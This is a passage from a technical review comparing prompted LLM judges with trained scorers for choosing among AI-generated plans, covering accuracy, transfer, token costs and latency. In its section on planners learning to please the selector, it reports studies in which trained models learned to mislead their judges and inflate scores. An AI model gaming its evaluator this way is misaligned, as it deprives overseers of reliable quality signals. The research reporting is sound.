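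Guan and Du did not compare their method with PairJudge or the trained V1. Its 15 wins therefore don't show whether a prompted comparison on five aspects would beat a model trained for the same side-by-side task.

### Small rankers for driving and navigation

Another approach is to score each candidate separately but train the scorer only on differences between candidates in the same pool. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for driving in *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans*. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, generates a default path and 16 random alternatives for the car's next five seconds. A very small network, which doesn't receive the camera images, then scores each path from its speed, acceleration, direction and agreement with the other paths, along with the car's recent motion.

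During training, the network minimises

L = average over k of [(s_k − s̄) − (y_k − ȳ)]²,

where s_k is its score for path k, y_k is the path's true quality, and s̄ and ȳ are the averages for that scene. Suppose three paths have true qualities of 8, 6 and 4, and the network scores them 3, 1 and −1. All the scores are too low, but both sets differ from their averages by +2, 0 and −2, so the loss is zero. The network only has to get the differences right within each scene, which answers much of the calibration complaint against separate scores.

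On 1,916 driving scenes, the ranker reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's path by about 15% for all three planners. For one planner, the distance fell from 2.06 to 1.74 metres. The best available path averaged 0.90 metres, so the ranker recovered about 28% of the possible gain. Choosing the path that agreed most with the others slightly increased the distance.

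People's ratings of the chosen paths hardly changed on the validation scenes, falling slightly for two planners and rising slightly for the third. The ranker had learned to get a stationary car moving, but it sometimes did so at the wrong time. For one planner, failures to start fell from 84% to 17% of the scenes where the car should have moved, but false starts rose from 5% to 32% of the scenes where it should have waited. The car should have waited in only 22 scenes, but false starts also rose for the other two planners. Bao and colleagues compared the ranker with the planner's default path and with simple rules, but not with a prompted judge.

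Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tiresias*, did include a prompted model. Their system plans movements for robots, vehicles and game characters from a written instruction. One trained ranker reads the instruction and the proposed movements. Another reads a video, generated by a separate model, of what those movements would lead to. All the selectors chose from the same eight plans:

| Selector | Success | Recovered gap |
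|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |
| Plan closest to the average | 24% | 28% |
| Prompted Qwen3.6, using generated videos | 26% | 33% |
| Trained video ranker | 28% | 38% |
| Trained movement ranker | 30% | 44% |
| Both rankers together | 39% | 67% |
| Perfect selector | 52% | 100% |

The video ranker and Qwen3.6 judged the same videos, and their results differed by only two points. The larger gain came from combining two kinds of evidence. Training also gave the rankers an advantage that would not always exist in practice. A plan counted as successful if it ended close to where a recorded example ended, and the rankers were trained on labels based on the same recordings. Qwen3.6 relied on general knowledge to judge which movements fitted the instruction. The experiment compares prompting with training but doesn't isolate the effect of comparing plans side by side.

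### Errors that only the whole plan reveals

A process reward model can approve every step of a plan that fails as a whole. Suppose a trip has a budget of $2,500. Each flight, hotel and meal may look reasonable, but together they cost $3,200. Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, built a scorer for such cases that reads the complete plan at once. With only 149 million parameters, it is tiny by current standards. It picks the plan with the lowest value of

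E = μ + λC,

where μ is the learned score (lower is better), C adds up the violations that an exact program finds, and λ sets the weight of those violations.

On travel plans, choosing at random gave an average violation score of 0.231. The full system, which combines a learned score with exact checks, reduced this to 0.046. The learned score alone reached 0.058, so it did detect real problems, but the exact checks alone had the lowest score, 0.038. The learned score could still be useful for qualities that the checks don't cover.

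Manchingal and colleagues compared the system with a step scorer only on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The system scored 97.0%, the step scorer 94.2%, and a majority vote 97.3%. Testing only on GSM8K leaves the main argument for whole-plan scoring untested, because a step scorer should struggle most with errors spread across a travel plan.

In another test, a prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each candidate alone from 1 to 10. The judge did better on reasoning about long stories (73.5% against 67.7%) and worse on competitive programming (73.9% against 88.6%). Both scored 99.9% on logic puzzles. The results for travel plans aren't comparable because the two must have chosen from different sets of candidates. The judge picked a plan with no violations on 55% of problems, but the main pools contained such a plan for only 42%.

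These results show how much a narrow scorer can achieve with the right training data. An older Skywork reward model, 54 times as large, scored 70.5% on the programming problems and 62.3% on the stories. On GSM8K it scored 82.1%, below the 92.7% that random choice would have scored.

### Outside the training data

Manchingal and colleagues then tested each scorer on the other four kinds of task without retraining it. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each scorer chose correctly. A travel plan counts as correct if it has no violations.

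| Trained on | School mathematics | Stories | Travel plans | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 97.0 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 92.4 |
| Stories | 93.9 | 67.7 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 89.0 |
| Travel plans | 93.1 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 56.4 | 33.5 |
| Programming | 92.5 | 58.9 | 43.3 | 88.6 | 31.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 94.9 | 64.9 | – | 51.1 | 99.9 |
| Random choice | 91.7 | 53.0 | 14.0 | 46.6 | 58.7 |

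In six of the 19 transfers, the scorer did worse than random choice. A scorer trained on mathematics or stories never picked a flawless travel plan, and those trained on travel plans or programming did badly on logic puzzles. The paper highlights the story scorer's 93.9% on school mathematics, but random choice got 91.7%.

A trained scorer can also be unreliable on subject matter similar to its training data. On the harder problems of MATH500, the scorer trained on school mathematics reached 65.6%, below the 68.4% for random choice. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that it had learned what a right answer looks like on the page. Similarly, the first version of the programming scorer gave higher scores to answers formatted like those of models that were usually right. Retraining its last layer removed this bias without lowering its accuracy.

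Trained rankers work better when the task stays the same and only the source of the plans changes. A driving ranker trained on one planner's paths was almost as accurate on two other planners as rankers trained for them. Its average distances were 1.75 and 1.52 metres, compared with 1.72 and 1.52 metres for those rankers. Wu and colleagues applied their rankers to two other planners without retraining and raised success rates from 11% to 56% and from 32% to 47%. This kind of transfer can also fail, as it did for a mathematics scorer that Manchingal and colleagues trained on one model's answers, which reached 90.5% on a mixed pool, slightly below random choice.

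#### Trained verifiers in law

Law is a useful test because most reward models are trained on general conversation or mathematics. In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè tested seven trained verifiers on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They generated the answers with Llama models of three sizes and used majority voting as the baseline.

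General verifiers improved on majority voting by about 1.4% on average with the smallest Llama model, but matched it or did worse with the two larger ones. A 70-billion-parameter verifier trained partly on legal material did better, with relative gains of 4.5%, 2.2% and 1.2% as the answering model grew. An 8-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same data had hardly any advantage over general ones.

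Majority voting competes well with trained verifiers when a question has only two or four possible answers. On the one benchmark with 32 options, the relative gain over majority voting was 10.2% for the legal verifier and 12.4% for a tree search guided by a large mathematics verifier. Accuracy was only around 20%, so these gains amount to about two percentage points. Choosing among plans is more like the 32-option case, because good plans seldom match each other. The weak average results in law may therefore understate how useful a trained verifier would be for plans. Romano and colleagues didn't test a prompted comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have done better.

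#### Warning signs

A trained scorer returns a number for any input, even one unlike its training data. Manchingal and colleagues therefore trained five slightly different versions of their scorer and measured how much they disagreed. This worked fairly well on travel plans, where declining to answer the 40% of problems with the most disagreement raised the share of flawless choices from 28.0% to 36.7%. On stories, the versions disagreed slightly more when the choice was right, so disagreement was a misleading sign of error.

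### When the prompted judge doesn't know the field

A general model was trained on text about law, chess and travel, so changing the task usually requires only a new prompt. But the prompt can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. One of Guan and Du's judges compared solutions by which one "demonstrates better domain expertise", a criterion that is of little use if the judge can't distinguish real expertise from a good imitation.

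The results for Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. On Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, asking five plain questions and using Skywork each yielded 130 correct answers, while a majority vote yielded 144. The model that wrote the answers was stronger than the judge, and its most common answer was a better guide to the correct answer than the judge's choice. Comparing by aspect yielded 149, only five more than the vote.

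When the judge is weaker than the planner, it therefore makes sense to check whether the judge selects better plans than any available measure of agreement, such as whether several plans reach the same end state. If it doesn't, the obvious remedy is a stronger judge. If no general model is good enough in the field but the outcomes of past plans were recorded, a scorer can be trained on those records, as the driving ranker was on recorded trips.

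Prompted judges and trained scorers also fail differently. A judge that can't evaluate the plans' content can reward clear, confident writing instead. A scorer applied to plans unlike its training data can favour a format that happened to be common among good answers in training. Agreement between a judge and a scorer is therefore somewhat better evidence that a plan is good than agreement between two copies of either, although both can still favour the same well-written but flawed plan.

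### When the planner learns to please the selector

Besides using the selector to pick from a finished pool of plans, developers can use its scores to train the model that writes them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many plans, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write plans like those that scored well. If the selector mistakenly gives some bad plans high scores, training will tend to make the model write more plans like them.

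Choosing from a pool has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose each plan's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the winning plan's scoring lead over the average plan is then error. A larger pool contains more good plans, but also more plans that the selector overrates. Training favors overrated outputs far more strongly than choosing among eight plans does, because the model can learn to produce them.

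Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with written answers. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained other models to score well with those judges.

When models were trained with judges that gave scores without reasoning first, the judges' scores kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Models trained with judges that reasoned first scored highly with gpt-oss-120b as well, but the researchers read the answers and found that these models had learned to mislead the judges. These problems were hard to predict from tests on a fixed set of answers, where the two kinds of trained judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well.

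Prompted judges were vulnerable too. GPT-4.1, a general model that played no part in the training, rated creative writing by one of these models, with 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Training with judges that compared pairs also produced an 8-billion-parameter model that outscored several much stronger ones, which is hard to explain by better writing alone. So comparing plans does not protect against a planner that has learned what earns high scores from judges, and a second language model is not a fully independent check.

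A selector can still help with training if real outcomes remain part of the reward. Kwok and colleagues added their prompted judge's progress scores to the ordinary reward for completing a robot task. The robot reached the same success rates in about 1.8 times fewer steps, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. By default, they added the scores only to successful attempts, so a high score could not increase the reward for a failed attempt. On mathematics problems, where they combined the judge's score with a check of the final answer, training was about 1.1 times as efficient.

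## Cost compared with trained scoring models

The five-aspect knockout found more right answers than Skywork, but with eight plans of 2,000 tokens each, it processes about 17 times as much text as a scoring model that reads every plan once. Most of the work for the scoring model comes earlier, when somebody has to collect labelled examples and train it.

### The text behind one decision

Call the number of plans n, the number of criteria m, the length of the task description p and the length of a plan s, both in tokens. The knockout that Guan and Du use has n − 1 matches of 2m calls each, one for every criterion and order, and every call contains the task and two plans. Separate yes-or-no checks need one call per plan and criterion, with one plan in each. A reward model reads each plan once and has no list of criteria. The input is therefore:

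- knockout: 2m(n − 1)(p + 2s)
- separate checks: nm(p + s)
- reward model: n(p + s)

The table gives the totals for eight plans, five criteria and a 200-token task. The last column replaces the plans with completed agent runs.

| Method | Calls | Input, plans of 2,000 tokens | Input, runs of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, both orders | 70 | 294,000 | 14.0 million |
| Separate checks | 40 | 88,000 | 4.0 million |
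| Reward model | 8 | 17,600 | 0.8 million |

For n long plans, the knockout requires reading 4(n − 1)/n times as much text as the separate checks. This ratio is 3.5 for eight plans and approaches four, the upper limit Guan and Du give, as the number of plans grows.

The judges also generate reasoning tokens, which an ordinary reward model does not. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b. Their 8-billion-parameter judge generated 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict at low effort and 982 at high effort, and its agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 79.9 to 89.3. At 1,000 tokens per verdict, the knockout requires generating 70,000 tokens and the separate checks 40,000.

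### What the tokens cost

OpenAI charges separate rates for input and output tokens, with a lower rate for cached input, which is text the system has recently processed. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three GPT-5.6 models, costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Google Cloud has charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Argon since 1 December 2026. The output rate also applies to the model's private reasoning.

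| One decision, with 1,000-token reasons | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, plans of 2,000 tokens | $0.14 | $2.58 |
| Separate checks, plans of 2,000 tokens | $0.07 | $1.15 |
| Knockout, runs of 100,000 tokens | $2.89 | $57.46 |
| Separate checks, runs of 100,000 tokens | $0.85 | $16.83 |

A reward model on rented hardware has no price per token, so the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite serves here as a rough guide. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists it as $0.10 per million input tokens. At that rate, a reward model would cost about $0.002 per decision for the short plans and $0.08 for the agent runs.

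Writing the eight short plans with Argon would cost about $0.33. Judging them with Argon therefore costs eight times as much as writing them, while judging them with Luna costs less than half as much.

For short plans, the judges' written reasons account for more than half of the cost, so shortening them saves a significant amount of money. For agent runs, the reasons account for about 3%, and nearly all the cost comes from reading the same runs repeatedly. In a knockout tournament of eight runs, the judges read each run 17.5 times on average.

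#### Two long runs in one prompt

Two 100,000-token runs plus the task come to 200,200 tokens, all of which must fit in the judge's context window. A scoring model needs room for only one run. Morph notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's input rate doubles above 200,000 tokens, so this prompt would also be charged at the higher rate. OpenAI lists separate rates for short and long prompts too, so the Luna figures for agent runs may be too low.

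Summarising the runs first reduces repeated reading. If Argon condenses each run to 5,000 tokens and then judges the summaries, the whole decision costs about $8 instead of $57, but a summary can omit the decisive step.

Caching is a safer way to save money. The five judges read the same two runs in the same order, so if the prompt puts the runs first and the criterion last, four of them can reuse the text processed for the first. Luna's cached rate is a tenth of its normal rate, so the cost of the knockout between agent runs would fall from $2.89 to about $0.87. Storing the text costs extra with some models, and the system has to finish processing the text for the first call before the others start.

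Repeated evaluations can multiply the cost further. Kwok and colleagues judged each pair of runs eight times on each of three criteria. Five runs form at most ten pairs, so one Terminal-Bench task could take 240 evaluations. If each run were 100,000 tokens long, the evaluations would use 48 million input tokens, which would cost about $10 with Luna. Some providers charge for the input only once when a program requests several replies to the same prompt, which would reduce the billed input to 6 million tokens.

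Spending more on a judge doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents and found the highest accuracy among the more expensive settings, in which the judge compared pairs and wrote out its reasoning. But cost alone didn't determine the gains. Judging the agents' whole process was less cost-effective because long runs used more tokens and were harder to judge.

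### SWAP's measured cost

Xiong and colleagues counted the tokens that different methods generated per problem on GSM8K, using Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Tokens generated per problem |
|---|---|
| One answer | 170 |
| SWAP without search | 310 |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 5,200 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 10,800 |
| SWAP | 12,400 |
| RAP | 18,600 |

SWAP generated 2.4 times as many tokens as the vote. The paper gives no token count for the process reward models, but they also ranked 32 solutions and scoring generates no tokens, so their total should be close to the vote's 5,200.

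Most of the difference can't be attributed to comparison. SWAP's total includes proposed actions, predicted states and graphs of statements, and Xiong and colleagues attribute its extra tokens over Tree of Thoughts to the predictions and the graphs. The total also includes the comparing model's explanations, but the paper doesn't count them separately. The table omits input tokens, which make up most of the text in a comparison. It therefore measures the output tokens for SWAP's whole search and gives little information about how many tokens selection uses.

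### What a trained scorer costs before its first decision

SWAP shows how much work training can take even without human labels. Xiong and colleagues fitted a separate comparing model for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Training pairs |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | 100,200 |
| GSM8K | 48,000 |
| ReClor | 28,700 |
| FOLIO | 14,100 |
| HumanEval | 10,400 |
| MBPP | 8,200 |

To make the pairs, several language models wrote solutions, and DeepSeek marked the first error in each wrong one. The system then tried three times to complete the solution from each marked step, and confirmed the error only if all three attempts failed. GPT-4o wrote explanations and later chose between conflicting verdicts for a further round of training. SWAP also compares candidates, so it requires both this training and the comparisons.

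Training data for physical tasks is harder to produce. Kwok and colleagues tested two robot reward models trained on about 45,000 episodes and about a million comparisons. Even at one minute each, 45,000 new episodes would take one robot 750 hours.

Computing can be the smaller part of the cost of training a scoring model. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on about 164,000 examples that gpt-oss-120b had labelled. One pass through the data took about ten hours on eight A100 GPUs. Judges that gave a score without reasoning needed one or two passes, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. Judges that reasoned first needed two or three passes and then a round of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours in total. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training costs at most $320 for the simpler judge and up to about $3,000 for the reasoning judge.

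Scorers often transfer badly to a new domain, so much of the labelling and training may have to be repeated. Xiong and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Full training worked better when there was enough data, but LoRA still helped considerably.

Training a scoring model can be worth the expense. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites using records of how they respond to a user, notes that a reward model with enough training data from the same domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run than a general model.

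### When training pays for itself

A trained scorer pays for itself after

F / (c_prompt − c_trained)

decisions, where F is the cost of training and the other two terms are the costs of one decision with each method.

A team that spends $15,000 on labelled plans and $5,000 on engineering and computing to train a scorer would save about $0.14 per decision compared with the Luna knockout, and would break even after 142,000 decisions. Compared with the Argon knockout, it would break even after 7,800. A ready-made reward model such as Skywork has no training cost for its user, so it is cheaper from the first decision.

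Hosting the scorer on a GPU at $2 an hour adds a fixed cost of about $1,460 a month. The scorer has to make more than 10,000 decisions a month before its savings over the Luna knockout cover that rent. At 50,000 decisions a month, the savings after rent would recover the $20,000 in about three and a half months.

The formula also assumes that both selectors are equally accurate. If the prompted judge chooses a right plan more often, the value of the extra right plans must be subtracted from the saving. Guan and Du's method chose the right answer about six percentage points more often than Skywork. With a gap that size, if a right plan were worth more than about $2.30, the scorer would never pay for itself against the Luna knockout, because the right plans it missed would be worth more than the cost of judging. A scorer trained for the particular task might well close that gap.

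#### Changing prices

OpenAI cut Luna's prices by 80% on 30 July 2026, from $1.00 to $0.20 for input and from $6.00 to $1.20 for output. The cut raised the break-even point for the same $20,000 scorer from 28,000 decisions to 142,000, so a team that had started training in June would have had to expect a payback time five times as long.

Prices can also rise. Argon's price doubled when a promotion ended at the end of November, which lowered the break-even point against it from about 15,500 decisions to 7,800.

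If the price of a prompted decision falls steadily by a factor f each year, the total saving has a ceiling however long the scorer stays in use. With V decisions a year and a starting cost of c, it is

V × c / ln f.

If Luna's price fell fivefold every year, a team would have to make more than about 225,000 decisions a year to ever recover the scorer's $20,000 cost, even with free hosting. For a team with fewer decisions, the prompted judge would be cheaper.

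### Delay

The rounds of a knockout have to run one after another. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 1,000-token verdict takes ten seconds, and the three rounds for eight plans take 30 seconds. Separate checks can all run at once and finish in ten seconds. A round robin can also finish in ten seconds, but it costs more because it needs four times as many calls as the knockout.

The waits add up when a search compares moves at every step, as SymPlanner does. If each step needed one ten-second batch of comparisons, sixteen steps would take nearly three minutes, not counting the time to propose the moves.

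Small trained scorers are much faster. *PoQ-Judge* (2026) tested three that rate answers without seeing a reference answer. The fastest took less than a millisecond, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with true quality. Another took 13 milliseconds and reached 0.68, and the most accurate reached 0.75. For a robot that has to choose a movement several times a second, a small scorer may be the only option.

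Requests can cost less when their results aren't needed immediately. According to Morph, Google halves its rates for requests it can process later in a batch.

### Judging during training

Judging takes more compute when the verdicts are used to train the model that writes the plans, because the judge has to assess every attempt. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the writing model and another 32 to host the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Hosting the judge took about 3,800 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as training it.

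Those figures are for a pointwise judge, which scores each answer alone. On the same hardware, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long. The model generated eight answers to each request, which form 28 pairs, so a pairwise judge has to process 56 answers instead of eight. At that rate, the 120-hour run would take about a month, so Liu and colleagues kept their pairwise experiments small.

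Comparing fewer pairs reduces the problem. When Kwok and colleagues used comparisons to train a model on mathematics, they ranked the answers with their pivot tournament instead of comparing every pair.

### Ways to save

The easiest way to reduce computation is to skip comparisons that can't affect the result. If eight mathematical solutions contain only three different answers, two comparisons are enough, using one solution for each answer. With plans, a simulator can group those that reach the same end state. This works only if the end state is all that matters, because grouping would treat the direct and roundabout block plans as equal.

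Using a smaller judge often saves more money than improving the comparison schedule. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured cost and accuracy on 1,753 requests with four responses each, using judges that scored each response alone. GPT-5.4 mini, with one added sentence about what to look for and eight scores per response, chose correctly 81.5% of the time. The full GPT-5.4 model with eight scores did equally well without the added sentence, but at about four times the cost. Most of the benefit of repeated scoring came from the first three scores.

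Lail and Markham counted ties as wrong, so part of the full model's 9.8-point gain from repeated scoring came from breaking ties. Ties fell from 20.4% of requests with one score to 4.5% with eight.

Sending only the hard cases to a larger judge wasn't worthwhile in Lail and Markham's tests. They treated a case as hard when the small judge's repeated scores varied widely, but that variation predicted mistakes only slightly better than chance. None of their three ways of using it beat the added sentence and repeated scores at a similar cost.

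Another option is to show the judge more plans at once. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that reads four responses together. This replaces six pairwise comparisons and cuts the input by about two-thirds for responses of 2,000 tokens. A prompted judge can do the same if the plans are short enough.

A cheap scorer can also screen the candidate plans first, so that the prompted judge compares only the highest-scoring ones. The table shows these savings for the eight 2,000-token plans, with Luna as the judge, five criteria and both orders.

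| Scheme | Judge calls | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full knockout | 70 | $0.143 |
| Scorer keeps four, then a knockout | 30 | $0.063 |
| All eight plans in each prompt | 10 | $0.044 |
| Three different answers, two matches | 20 | $0.041 |
| Scorer keeps two, then one match | 10 | $0.022 |

The figure for showing all eight plans is probably too low, because the judge would have more to write about.

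Screening saves money without losing accuracy if the scorer keeps the right plan at least as reliably as the matches it replaces. In the earlier example, with one right plan in eight and a judge that is right in 85% of matches, a full knockout chooses the right plan 61% of the time. If a scorer puts the right plan in the top four 90% of the time, screening followed by two rounds of matches chooses it 65% of the time, for less than half the cost. If the scorer does so only 75% of the time, the success rate falls to 54%. These figures assume independent errors, and plans that survive the screening may be harder to judge than the rest.

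The scorer also needs a fine enough scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a prompted judge on 5,000 requests with four answers each. When the judge scored each answer separately, 67% of pairs tied. In a follow-up with two answers per request, separate scoring recovered 21.1% of the possible gain over random choice, while direct comparison recovered 61.2%. With a scorer that coarse, the cutoff will often fall among tied plans, and the system should send all of them to the judge instead of dropping some at random.
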